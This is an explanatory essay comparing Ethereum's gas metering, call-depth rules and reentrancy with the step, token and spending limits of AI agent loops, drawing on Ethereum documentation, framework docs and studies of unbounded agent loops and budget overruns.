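# Resource metering and reentrancy: what smart contracts teach about agent loops

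## Why compare an agent loop with a smart contract?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger of which thousands of computers keep identical copies. The program can hold money and data, and it runs when a user or another program calls it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools (a command line, a file editor, a web search) by ordinary software that runs the model repeatedly until the task ends. People mostly use contracts to hold and move money, and agents to write code or look things up, but the builders of both face the same two engineering problems. First, somebody has to pay for every step, and often nobody can tell beforehand how many steps there will be. Second, the program hands control to outside code, which may call back into the program before the earlier work has finished. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, has had to deal with both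 problems since its launch in 2015.

### One transaction, two contracts

Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* defines a contract as code plus data at a particular address on the blockchain. Programmers call the data the contract's state, or its storage. Following Nick Szabo, people usually compare a contract to a vending machine, which takes money and a selection and dispenses a snack without a shopkeeper. The documentation's sample contract sells cupcakes from an initial stock of 100. For each purchase, it checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain, then subtracts the cupcakes from its own count and adds them to the buyer's.

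A contract runs only when somebody sends a transaction, which *Transactions*, another page of the same documentation, describes as a signed instruction from an account. The transaction specifies the contract, the function to run, any money to send and a gas limit. Gas is the unit Ethereum uses to measure work. Every operation uses some amount of gas, and the sender pays for each unit in ether. A plain transfer of money uses 21,000 gas. In a worked example in *Gas and fees*, the rate is 12 billionths of an ether per unit, so the transfer costs 0.000252 ether.

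Suppose Alice buys from a shop contract that takes payment in another digital currency, and a separate currency contract keeps the balances. Alice signs a transaction with a limit of 1,000 gas (real figures are far larger), and the network sets aside the fee for all of it. A validator, one of the computers that assemble and check blocks of transactions, runs the shop's code and subtracts the gas each operation uses. After using 600 gas, the shop calls the currency contract. *Smart contract security* explains that an outside call pauses the caller, including its memory, until the call returns, so the two contracts never run at the same time. The currency contract moves the balance, uses 300 gas and returns. The shop resumes with 100 gas left. If it finishes with 40 unused, Alice gets the fee for those 40 back. Every other computer that checks the block repeats the same steps and must arrive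 at the same new state.

Alice's single gas limit covered both contracts. If the shop had run out of gas near the end, the network would have undone the changes in both and kept the fee.

The pause in the middle also causes the other problem. While the shop waits, the currency contract's code is running, and that code may contain a call to the shop. *Security Considerations*, part of the manual for the widely used contract language Solidity, explains that any call from contract A to contract B hands control to B, which can then call back into A before the first call is complete. The return call is a callback, and entering a program again before an earlier call to it has finished is reentrancy. Reentrancy is often harmless, but it does harm when A has only half updated its records. For instance, if A pays out money before reducing the customer's balance, the second call will use the old balance.

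### One agent run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The prompt is converted into tokens, integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

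The model doesn't run tools itself; it only outputs structured text requesting a call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) states that the application is responsible for deciding whether to execute that call. Conventional code therefore always sits between the model's output and the tool, and this code can count calls, reject them or delay them.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short run in which a user wants some failing tests fixed. In the first turn, the model outputs a call to the test command, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. In the second, the model reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth reply is plain text reporting the fix, and the run ends because the reply contains no tool call. A "turn" here is one model call together with the tool calls it produces. Bolin uses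 the same word for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls, so a limit of "twenty turns" is ambiguous unless the definition is given. The narrower definition is more useful for counting work.

An agent's state, the counterpart of a smart contract's storage, is kept in several places. Codex sends the whole history with every request, so the server doesn't need to keep anything between calls. The text the model receives is its context, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens one call can use, including both input and output. The rest of the agent's state is in the files it has edited, notes saved for later sessions, and any database its tools can write to.

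Because every turn resends the history, the total number of tokens the model reads grows quadratically with the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000 = 110,000 tokens over ten turns. Over twenty turns it reads 420,000, nearly four times as many. In general, if each of n turns adds k tokens, the model reads k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. Bolin acknowledges the quadratic growth and describes the remedy, a cache that reuses earlier computation when the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. With cache hits, computation grows only linearly with the length of the conversation. Changing the list of tools partway through a run can lose this benefit.

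A tool may also call the model, in which case the agent has callbacks too. *Tool Reentrancy Is the Bug Class Your Function-Calling Layer Doesn't Know Exists* (Pan, tianpan.co, April 2026) opens with an example from an unnamed system. Tool A called the model, which selected tool B. Tool B called the model to format its output, and the model selected tool A again before A's first call had finished. The run hit a recursion limit and crashed after twenty-five tool calls.

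### Work with no known end

Bitcoin's scripting language has no loops, so the work a transaction requires is proportional to its length. Ethereum allows loops so that it can run arbitrary programs. Buterin (2014), one of Ethereum's founders, pointed out in *On Transaction Fees, And The Fallacy of Market-Based Solutions* that without fees, a transaction of less than 150 bytes could run forever. As soon as a miner (the validator's predecessor) published a block containing it, the entire network would freeze, because every computer has to run the same code.

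The network cannot, in general, screen out programs that never stop, because no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it will halt. This is known as the halting problem. A filter can catch the obvious cases or ban loops altogether, but programs without loops can still run for a very long time. Suppose there are fifty-one contracts, numbered 0 to 50, and each except the last calls the next one twice. None of them contains a loop, yet a single call to contract 0 leads to two calls to contract 1, four to contract 2, and 2^50, about a million billion, to contract 50. With gas, nobody needs to know whether a program would ever halt by itself, because it is stopped when its gas runs out.

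Metering also has an economic purpose. By Buterin's rough figures, a miner could process a transaction for less than $0.00001, but thousands of other computers each bore the same small cost, for a total of about $0.05. A miner that set its own fee would charge far too little, so every operation carries a charge that the sender can't negotiate away.

With an agent, the uncertainty comes from the number of model calls. Each call does end, because the context window bounds its length. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's command-line coding agent, calls the harness "purely mechanical". If the model's reply asks for tools, the harness runs them and calls the model again, so the exit depends on the model's output. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an open-source project, bisheng. A loop there keeps calling the model as long as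 the replies request web searches, and it adds each request to the history, with no cap on rounds or time. The loop can exit, but Hou and colleagues write that this "is not a deterministic bound". Reading the source code won't reveal how many times the loop will run, because that depends on the model, the prompt and what the tools return.

The context window's size limit does not necessarily stop an agent loop. When the history in Codex grows past a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and continues the loop. In the autopilot mode of GitHub's agent, if the loop ends before the model has marked the task as complete, the harness inserts a prompt to continue and restarts the loop.

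Agent loops are easier to limit than smart contracts. A harness belongs to one operator, who can stop the loop after twenty turns with a line or two of code, whereas Ethereum needs thousands of strangers' computers to agree on the price of every operation. But Ethereum makes the limit compulsory, and for agents it's often optional. Anthropic's development kit sets no default limit on turns or spending, although the documentation recommends a budget for agents in production. The person who types a request to an agent also may not be the one paying for it. Alice chose her own gas limit and paid her own fee, but an agent's bill goes to whoever deployed it.

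### The parts side by side

The table pairs the parts of the two systems. "Close" means that the paired parts do the same job in much the same way, so a rule for one has a fair chance of working for the other. "Loose" means that they are similar, but a rule for one may not work for the other.

| Smart contract | Agent loop | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, with a limit that the sender sets | Token budget, a cap on the tokens a run may use | Loose |
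| Call to another contract | Tool call | Close |
| Contract storage | The agent's context, files and memory | Loose |
| Callback into a contract that is still waiting | Tool that invokes the model before the tool has returned | Close |

### Who has drawn the comparison

Few people have compared agent loops with smart contracts, and most have done so only in passing. The most explicit statement about metering is in *Token Budgets* (Khan, June 2026), a paper that mainly catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Its discussion of related work lists Ethereum's gas metering among the closest earlier patterns for agent budgets, next to a request limiter and a system of time budgets from the programming language Rust. According to Khan, gas and agent budgets both set the resource aside before the work begins. Khan says the main difference is that the cost of gas is intrinsic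 to the program and computable in advance, while an outside company's tokenizer and price list fix the cost of a model call after the fact. Ethereum's rules do fix what each operation costs, but because of the halting problem, nobody can work out the total for every program without running it.

*Blockchain has gas fees. AI has token economics* (Butler, 2026), a blog post from March 2026, also compares gas fees to token costs. It focuses more on price than on limits. Butler argues that a small job should go to a cheap model with little reasoning, just as a low-value transaction should go through cheaply.

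Pan's essay discusses reentrancy but never mentions smart contracts. It takes the word from systems programming, where it concerns whether a function can safely start again before its previous call has finished, and refers the reader to the literature on locks from around 1980. Pan compares an agent to an interpreter, a program that reads and runs other programs. The model is the evaluating function, the tools are the standard library, and the conversation history is the heap, the memory where a running program keeps its data. The analogy is useful because it gives the agent a call stack, a record of which calls are still open. A harness needs a record like this to detect when a call to a tool has led back to the same tool before finishing.

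Khan covers metering, with a few sentences on Ethereum, and Pan covers reentrancy without discussing Ethereum. Very little published work treats both problems together and tests Ethereum's solutions on agents. A full comparison therefore has to combine the literature that Ethereum's developers have been writing since 2014 with the literature on agents, which dates largely from 2025 and 2026.

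## What happens when a smart contract runs out of gas?

A smart contract that runs out of gas stops immediately. The network reverts the call, undoing every change the call made, and keeps all the gas the call received. If this was the outermost call, the whole transaction fails. If another contract made the call, that contract gets a failure code and can continue. Some well-known bugs come from contracts that continue without checking whether the call failed.

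### From the gas limit to the halt

The sender's gas limit first has to cover the base charge of 21,000 gas, and the contract's code can use the rest. Before each instruction, the computers running the code compare the gas it requires with the gas remaining. If enough remains, they subtract that amount and carry out the instruction. Otherwise they halt the contract, so no instruction starts without enough gas to finish. An Ethereum improvement proposal on checking contract code before deployment takes this rule from the Yellow Paper, the network's formal specification, which lists insufficient gas among six conditions that halt a contract. The software tests for all six before each instruction.

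Suppose Bob sends a transaction with a limit of 100,000 gas to a contract that adds four new entries to its storage. Each new entry uses 20,000 gas, ignoring smaller charges. The base charge of 21,000 leaves 79,000 gas, and the first three entries reduce that to 19,000. This is 1,000 less than the fourth entry needs, so the contract halts. The network deletes the three finished entries, and Bob pays for all 100,000 units, including the 19,000 that no instruction used.

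A contract can also end a call deliberately, for instance when the buyer has sent too little money. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to change some of Ethereum's gas prices, restates how the two endings differ. In both cases the network undoes the call's changes, but it returns the unused gas to the caller after a deliberate revert and takes all of it after a forced halt. If Bob's contract had detected that it had too little gas for the fourth entry and reverted, Bob would have paid for 81,000 units and kept the other 19,000. Either way, he pays for the three deleted entries, because the network's computers did that work.

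### When only an inner call fails

When an outer contract calls an inner one, it passes along part of its gas. If the inner contract uses up its share, the network undoes that contract's changes and those of any contract it called. The outer contract's earlier changes stand, and it receives a failure code and continues with the gas it kept. If the outer contract later runs out too, the network also undoes the changes made by inner calls that succeeded, as in Alice's purchase.

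The outer contract's response to the failure code depends on how its programmer wrote the call. An ordinary function call in Solidity checks the result automatically and, if the call failed, reverts the caller too. The lower-level functions `call` and `send` only return `false`, according to the Solidity manual, and the caller continues unless its own code checks that value.

tanim0la, in a 2023 article for the training company RareSkills, shows what can go wrong in an auction. When a higher bid arrives, the contract refunds the previous leader with `send`, ignores the answer and installs the new leader. If the refund fails, the previous leader has lost both the auction and the money.

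But if the auction reverts whenever a refund fails, a bidder whose contract always fails when it receives money can never be outbid, because every higher bid triggers the failing refund and reverts. The Solidity manual warns that a recipient can block the sender's progress this way, and it recommends a "withdraw" pattern. With this pattern, the auction only records what it owes each losing bidder, and the bidders collect their money in separate transactions, so a failed refund affects only the person collecting it.

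### The 63/64 rule

In Ethereum's first year, a refund could fail even when there was plenty of gas, because calls could nest at most 1,024 levels deep and any call beyond that depth failed. An attacker could make the auction's refund fail by arranging for the auction to run at the deepest permitted level. Contract authors therefore had to account for call depth as well as gas.

*Gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations* (Buterin, 2016), better known as EIP-150, proposed a remedy during the denial-of-service attacks of autumn 2016, and the network adopted it in the Tangerine Whistle upgrade. Until then, a caller could forward all of its gas. Under EIP-150, it can forward at most 63/64 of the gas it has left after paying for the call itself. A caller with 640,000 gas left at that point can forward at most 630,000, keeping at least 10,000 to react if the inner call fails.

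The same fraction applies at each level, so a chain of calls that starts with G units of gas has at most G × (63/64)^N left at depth N. At 1,024 levels, the fraction is about one ten-millionth. The largest transaction Ethereum now accepts, at nearly 16.8 million gas, would have fewer than two units left at that depth, and adding two numbers uses three. The actual amount would be even lower because each call also uses gas. Ethereum still has the 1,024-level limit, but gas runs out long before a chain of calls can reach it. EIP-150 put the practical maximum at about 340 levels.

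The 1/64 that the caller keeps can be too little. The caller in the example has 10,000 gas left, but storing a new entry to record that the call failed takes at least 20,000. To be sure of having that much left, it would need 1,280,000 before the call, which is 64 times as much. A programmer who needs a particular reserve has to forward less than the maximum.

As tanim0la explains, EIP-150 also made the gas amount specified for a call a maximum. If less gas is available, the call goes ahead with that amount, whereas previously it would have failed. An inner call can therefore start with less gas than the programmer intended.

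### Lerner's objections

Lerner, a designer of a rival blockchain called RSK, left the 63/64 rule out of RSK and explained why in Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2020). Lerner's main objection concerns gas estimation. A sender who sets the limit too low loses the entire fee, so wallet software tries to estimate a sufficient limit beforehand. Under the 63/64 rule, that limit can be much higher than what the transaction will consume, because every nested call holds back a share of the gas. For a contract 44 calls deep to receive a given amount, the sender has to start with about twice as much, since (64/63)^44 ≈ 2. The network returns the unused gas at the end, but the sender needs the money for it up front. Lerner calculates that in the worst case the limit could be more than a hundred times the gas consumed.

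Most Ethereum software finds a transaction's gas limit by trial and error. It runs the transaction with one limit, checks whether the gas runs out, and halves the range of possible limits each time. In 2020, when a transaction could use up to 12.5 million gas, this took about 23 runs. In 2019 Lerner wrote a contract designed to be hard to estimate, and the estimate took 38 seconds on an ordinary computer. Even a perfect estimate can be out of date by the time the transaction runs, because other transactions may have changed the contracts it calls.

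Lerner also doubts that the rule makes new contracts safer. By 2020, the Solidity compiler warned programmers who forgot to check the result of `send` or `call`, so the rule mainly protected old contracts. One estimate found about 1,500 old contracts with this flaw. Lerner suspects that the more important reason for the rule was a weakness in some of the programs that run Ethereum. These programs kept a separate list of pending changes for each open call, so a balance query at depth 1,000 might search a thousand lists while the caller paid gas for searching only one.

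RSK limits nesting to 400 levels instead. For Ethereum, Lerner proposed a variant called RSKIP209, which still locks 1/64 of the gas at each call but returns it only when the whole transaction ends. The required gas limit is then the gas consumed plus the gas locked, which the software can compute in a single run. The variant would still restrict nesting, but a caller couldn't use the locked gas to handle a failed inner call, so programmers would have to reserve gas themselves.

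### Lists that outgrow the limit

A sender can't prevent every out-of-gas failure by buying more gas, because Ethereum limits how much each transaction and block can use. *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (EconoTimes, November 2026) gave the block limit as 60 million gas. A single transaction could once use a block's entire limit, according to the security firm Sigma Prime. In *EIP-7825*, Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) proposed capping each transaction at 16,777,216 gas (2^24), whatever the block limit. They argued that very large transactions slow down the checking of blocks and make denial-of-service attacks easier. The Fusaka upgrade introduced the cap in December 2025. *Capping Transaction Gas*, a study of 252 million transactions over six months, found that the cap would mainly affect a few sophisticated users, none of whom would have paid more than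 0.27 ether extra.

These limits can disable a contract permanently. Suppose a contract pays a dividend to every member of a club in one loop, at 30,000 gas per member. After the base charge, the largest possible transaction has 16,756,216 gas left, enough for 558 members. Once the club has 559 members, every attempt to pay the dividend runs out of gas, and the network undoes the payments already made in that attempt. If the loop is the only way to get money out of the contract, the money is stuck there. The same code worked when its author tested it with ten members.

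The Solidity manual warns that such loops can exceed the block limit, but the transaction cap is now the limit that matters for most of them. Without the cap, the same loop could have paid 1,999 members in a 60-million-gas block, so introducing the cap would have made the loop fail for a club of 1,000. Raising the block limit wouldn't fix this. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter acknowledge that users will have to split large transactions into smaller ones. Users can do this only if the contract's author has provided for it.

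If anyone can join the club, an outsider can deliberately add entries to the list until the function fails for everyone. This weakness is called unbounded mass iteration in MadMax, a research tool for finding gas-related flaws in contracts. *Rising Gas Prices Are Threatening Our Security*, by the security firm Dedaub, summarises the attack. Dedaub warned that two changes to Ethereum's price list would make the attack cheaper, because when each step of the loop costs more, an attacker needs fewer entries to push it over the limit.

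The withdraw pattern also solves this problem. Members who collect their own dividends each pay the gas for a single transfer, no matter how many other members there are. If a contract must process a whole list, it can handle part of the list in each transaction and store its position so that the next transaction continues from there.

### Recording a request that never ran

A person who has no ether to pay for gas can still use a contract by signing a request and giving it to a forwarder, who submits it to a relayer contract and pays the fee. The relayer makes an inner call to carry out the request. It also keeps a record of the requests it has handled, since otherwise anyone could submit the same signed request twice.

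Consensys Diligence's *Griefing* describes a simplified relayer that marks a request as executed, makes the inner call and ignores the result. The forwarder chooses the gas limit, and a hostile forwarder can set it high enough for the relayer to finish but too low for the inner call to succeed. The request then stays marked as executed even though the inner call failed, and when an honest forwarder submits it again, the relayer rejects it as a duplicate. Security specialists call this insufficient-gas griefing, because the hostile forwarder gains nothing directly and even pays a small fee. A forwarder that submitted every request first could censor all of the relayer's users. The 63/64 rule doesn't prevent this, because the gas it reserves for the caller may be enough for the relayer to finish.

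Consensys Diligence suggests two fixes. In the first, the user signs a minimum amount of gas along with the request, and the contract that carries out the request checks on entry that it has at least that much. The sample code makes this check inside the inner call, so a failed check reverts only that call. A relayer that still ignored the result would keep its false record. To prevent this, the relayer must either revert the whole transaction when the inner call fails or check the gas itself before it writes anything. Because of the 63/64 rule, a relayer that checks the gas itself must have at least 640,000 gas, plus the gas charged for the call itself, to deliver 630,000.

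The second fix is to accept requests only from trusted forwarders. It is simpler, but users then depend on a few parties who could refuse to forward their requests.

Reverting after every failure is risky too. Some requests fail for reasons other than too little gas, such as a sale that has already closed. If the relayer reverts, it keeps no record of the attempt, so anyone can submit the signed request again later, when it might succeed against the user's wishes. To treat these failures as final, the relayer has to distinguish them from failures caused by too little gas.

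### Why leftover gas is a poor clue

Some contracts make this distinction by checking how much gas remains after the inner call. If the inner call used all the gas it received, the caller has little more than the 1/64 it kept, so it can treat the small remainder as a sign of starvation and revert. Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, shows how fragile that reasoning is.

Silva and colleagues' proposal, which is part of Glamsterdam, charges separately for adding data to the blockchain's permanent records. A transaction may carry gas beyond the 16.8 million cap, but the excess goes into a reserve that can be used only for new data. The 63/64 rule doesn't apply to this reserve, so the caller passes all of it to the inner call and gets the same amount back if that call fails. If the inner call reverts deliberately, the caller also gets back any ordinary gas the call spent on new data,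 since that data no longer exists. A failed call can therefore leave its caller with more gas than it would under today's rules.

The security firm ChainSecurity analysed the consequences in October 2026. It found that a contract might now have enough gas to store a failure permanently where it would previously have run out and reverted the transaction, according to Radar Digital's *Ethereum delays Glamsterdam on Hoodi over contract risks* (2026). In simulations reported by EconoTimes, developers of the Juicebox payment system saw a contract deliver a digital collectible after the payment for it had failed. ChainSecurity also found that a fixed amount of gas that used to be sufficient may now be too little, because the gas needed to create a storage entry rises from 22,100, including gas for access, to 110,020. Radar Digital adds that the analysis shows risks under particular conditions and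 no attacks on the main network.

Most contracts will be unaffected. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a replay of past transactions under the new prices. The large majority had the same outcome, and a higher gas limit fixed most of the problems. Contracts that failed even with much more gas typically had fixed gas amounts in their code or behaved differently depending on how much gas remained. In later reviews, ChainSecurity and Dedaub identified about 200 categories of contract that the changes could affect, though EconoTimes points out that these are not confirmed faults.

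Developers postponed a test of the Glamsterdam upgrade on the Hoodi test network while they investigated, then decided to go ahead without changing the rules. The test is now set for 15 December (Chowdhary, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, 2026). Hoodi's block limit will rise to 200 million gas at the same time. Beiko's *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (2026) reported in May that developers wanted at least that much on the main network after the upgrade. The main network has no date for Glamsterdam yet (Cryptured, *Ethereum Sets 15 December for Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet*, 2026), and its limit will stay at 60 million gas until the upgrade.

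### Rules for any metered program

Several lessons from Ethereum apply to any program that pays for its work and calls other programs. One is to check that the budget covers an operation before starting it, because a later check can detect an overrun only after the money is spent. The program needs to know only the price of the next step, or an upper bound on it.

When a step fails, the program should undo what that step changed, so that later steps don't build on half-finished work. Ethereum can do this completely because all the changes are in records that the network controls. Agents often take actions with effects outside their harness's control, such as sending an email, and have no general way to undo them.

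The caller also needs a reserve that the called program can't use. Its size should depend on what the caller has to do after a failure, such as saving a record or notifying a user, because a fixed fraction may be too small for even one of these.

Finally, a program should never record success before it knows the result of the inner call. The flawed relayer wrote its record early to stop a second submission while the first was still running. It could have done this without a false record by marking the request as "started" and changing the mark to "done" only after the inner call succeeded, or by reverting the early record along with everything else when the call failed.

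## Why do agent loops keep running when frameworks have limits?

Most popular frameworks for building agents can stop a loop after a fixed number of steps, and some related products can stop it after it spends a fixed amount of money. Loops still keep running because some limits are off by default, developers raise others that interrupt legitimate work, and many limits that are on don't cover the part of the program that repeats.

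### What the limits count

A framework supplies a ready-made harness, so most agents start with its built-in limit. Two widely used frameworks are LangChain's LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which OpenAI's *Running agents* describes. Other software around the agent can also set limits. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from agents to the companies that run the models, and its *Agent Iteration Budgets* explains how to cap a session. Docker Agent runs agents from a configuration file, where a developer can set the spending caps described in Docker's *Budget*.

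| Software | What it counts | Default | What the caller receives at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Super-steps (rounds of the graph) in one run | 25 | An exception |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Trips round the loop in one run | 10 | An exception, or a fallback answer if the developer has written one |
| LiteLLM | Model calls or dollars in one session | No limit | Error 429, "Too Many Requests" |
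| Docker Agent | Dollars, tokens or working time in one session | No limit | A message that names the limit, and an event that other software can read |

LangGraph's default of 25 comes from the documentation for its JavaScript version, and LangChain's Python reference gives the same default in its entry *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*. The figure of 10 for the Agents SDK comes from Tessl, a site with guides to software packages. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has a similar cap on iterations called `max_iter`.

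An exception is an error that stops the calling program unless that program catches it. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that after this exception they could retrieve neither the final output nor the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have done some of the work. The user caught the exception and tried one more round, which raised the same exception.

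The names of these limits can be misleading. OpenAI's `max_turns` counts iterations of the loop, but its newer guide also calls an entire run "one application-level turn". LangGraph's limit is called a "recursion limit", but it counts rounds of the graph whether or not anything calls itself.

A LangGraph agent is a graph whose nodes are pieces of code. Typically, one node calls the model and another runs the tools. Each model call takes one super-step, and so does each batch of tool calls, regardless of its size. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the developer nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, explained from the source code that the 60 tool calls probably ran in about 16 batches, so the run used only 33 to 35 super-steps.

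The count also depends on code that has little to do with the task. Developers can add hooks that run before or after each model call, and some kinds of hook use up a super-step. By pawel-twardziak's formula, a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls without hooks, but only 12 with one hook before each call and another after it. pawel-twardziak recommends separate caps on model calls and tool calls, chosen to suit the product, with the recursion limit set far above them as a last resort.

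A step limit controls spending poorly because the cost of a model call depends on how much text the model reads and writes. When Khan tested step limits as substitutes for a spending cap, the worst run cost nearly fourteen times the intended amount.

LiteLLM can count dollars directly if each request carries a session ID, and developers can make it reject requests without one. Before each call, it compares the session's spending so far with the cap. It adds the call's cost afterwards, so the last permitted call can exceed the cap. The sample error message in the documentation shows $5.0032 spent against a cap of $5.00. The counters expire after an hour by default, so a longer loop may get a new allowance. LiteLLM returns error 429 when a session is over budget, but web services also use that error when a client sends requests too fast, and client software often responds by waiting and trying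 again. A harness that treats every 429 this way could keep retrying until the counter expires, even though the message identifies the error as a budget problem.

Docker Agent checks its budgets between turns, so it can also overshoot, by at most the turn in progress. A model with no known price adds nothing to the dollar count, though the run displays a warning. Several agents can share one named budget. If a main agent and its eight helpers share a $0.50 budget, they all stop when their combined spending reaches about $0.50, whereas separate $0.50 caps would let the helpers spend $4 between them.

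### Limits that interrupt legitimate work

A low default will sometimes stop an agent that is making progress. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the help page for the exception, acknowledges that complex graphs may reach the default limit even when nothing is wrong. It advises developers who expected only a few rounds to look for an infinite loop, and those with a complex graph to pass a higher limit. The sample code uses 1,000, forty times the default. This gets rid of the exception, but a program that does have an infinite loop can now run forty times as many steps before anything stops it.

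Khan's catalogue of budget overruns includes a similar problem in Pydantic AI, another framework. A multi-agent example in the framework's own documentation failed because it exceeded the default token limit.

Lowering the limit can be harder than raising it. According to LangChain's Python reference, one of its components accepts no recursion limit below 25 because a lower value would break valid runs. The component ignores a lower value and uses the next applicable setting or the default. A developer who asks it to stop after 10 super-steps therefore gets a limit of at least 25.

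Ethereum wallets can estimate a gas limit from trial runs that use no gas, but a trial run of an agent costs about as much as the real run. It may also predict the real run poorly, since the model can call different tools the next time.

### Loops that no limit covers

Hou and colleagues searched published code for loops without an effective limit. They collected 6,549 Python projects from GitHub that used any of eight agent frameworks, leaving out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. They wrote a program called IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loop") to analyse the 33 million lines of code without running it.

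IAL-Scan first translates each framework's way of calling models, running tools and handing work to other agents into a common form. This is necessary because a loop in LangGraph may be two nodes connected in both directions, and the source code may not contain `while` or `for`. IAL-Scan then looks for cycles that include something costly, such as a model call, or something that grows, such as the message history. For each cycle, it identifies what determines whether the cycle repeats and checks whether a fixed limit applies. An exit that depends on the model's reply doesn't count as a limit.

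The analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. The language model GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74, and two of the researchers examined each by hand. They confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six were real loops, but they had limits that IAL-Scan missed, such as a counter outside the loop body.

Seventeen of the 68 loops retry a failed step with no limit on attempts. Sixteen, including the web-search loop in bisheng, keep calling the model as long as it requests tools. Fourteen are conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The remaining 21 include workflows that contain cycles and messages that re-enter the agent. In a quarter of the 68, a tool leads back into an agent.

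The retry loops often begin as sensible error handling. In a project called LiteRAG, the program requests a plan from the model and repeats the request until it can parse the reply. The code discards parsing errors, and it also repeats the request when a plan parses but fails a later check. If the model keeps producing plans in the wrong format, the loop continues, and each request costs money.

Hou and colleagues found a subtler case in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA's collection of AI blueprints. The code starts a loop with no end condition and calls the model with a list of tools. If the reply contains a tool call or usable text, the function returns the reply and the loop ends. If the reply is blank, the code adds a prompt for a real answer to the history and calls the model again. This works well for an occasional blank, but the code doesn't count them. If the model kept returning blanks,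 the loop would continue with a slightly longer history each time, and the operator would pay for every call. Limiting the loop to three blank replies would fix the problem.

LangGraph's recursion limit counts super-steps, so it wouldn't stop a loop like this if the whole loop ran inside one node. LangGraph would still be on the same super-step after a thousand model calls.

### Bound coverage

Hou and colleagues use the term "bound coverage" for whether a limit applies to the path that repeats. Their example is an agent that has its own turn limit but runs inside a larger loop that evaluates its work.

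Suppose a writing agent has a limit of ten turns per run. A second agent evaluates each draft, and an outer loop reruns the writing agent until the evaluator accepts one. If the evaluator rejects 200 drafts, the writing agent may use 2,000 turns, in addition to the evaluator's model calls. The framework raises no exception because no single run has exceeded its limit.

When loops are nested, their limits multiply. If the outer loop allows five drafts, each draft allows ten turns, and the harness makes up to three attempts at each model call, the writing agent can make 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 calls. The person who set the ten-turn limit may expect far fewer. If any one of the three levels has no limit, the total number of calls has no maximum.

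A developer can also undo a limit by catching the exception raised when the agent reaches it. LangGraph's limit covers one run. pawel-twardziak shows how to save an agent's progress, catch the exception and resume the same task with a higher limit. This is useful if it happens once, but if the resuming code is in a loop, the agent gets a new allowance every time it reaches the limit.

IAL-Scan counts a framework's default limit as coverage if that limit applies to the repeating path, so it does not report a loop just because the developer left the limit at its default. Hou and colleagues judged that no strong limit covered the repetition in any of the 68 confirmed cases.

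Of the 74 loops the scan reported, 68 were confirmed, a precision of 91.9%. Precision measures how often an alert was correct. It doesn't measure how often deployed agents loop without stopping, and nobody ran the 47 projects to find out. A loop that could go on forever may nearly always stop after two rounds, because models usually produce a plan in the right format or stop requesting tools.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the 6,549, but that is also an unreliable estimate of how many have the flaw. Hou and colleagues found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed by using two other methods based on language models. They ran these only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so the other 6,285 may contain more. The filtering step also gave different results in three runs on the same 340 candidates, with GPT-5.5 keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

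### Overruns that users have reported

Khan's catalogue, which draws on complaints instead of code, provides evidence that such failures cost people money. Khan searched the public issue trackers of agent projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, using terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". The search led to 110 entries from 21 projects, dated from 2023 to April 2026. Khan classes 63 as confirmed incidents. Another 28 are acknowledgements by maintainers that a budget feature is missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a feature, and five are borderline.

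Khan also sorts all 110 entries by what went wrong:

| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Problems with seeing or measuring cost | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Retry loops are the largest group in the catalogue, as they were in the code scan. The two studies used different methods, so their agreement is some evidence that unlimited retries are a common way for agents to overspend. Many of the other entries don't involve endless loops. In Mastra, one of the catalogued frameworks, a component that observes the agent's work sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call, which a turn limit would have counted the same as any other call.

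The group sizes are rough. Two people classified the entries independently, and Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.44 for the eight mechanisms, but 0.837 for a simpler set of four labels (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request). The headline count of 63 incidents is part of what Khan calls a coarser editorial grouping, and doesn't follow directly from either classification. Khan notes that the line between an incident and a feature request is the hardest to draw.

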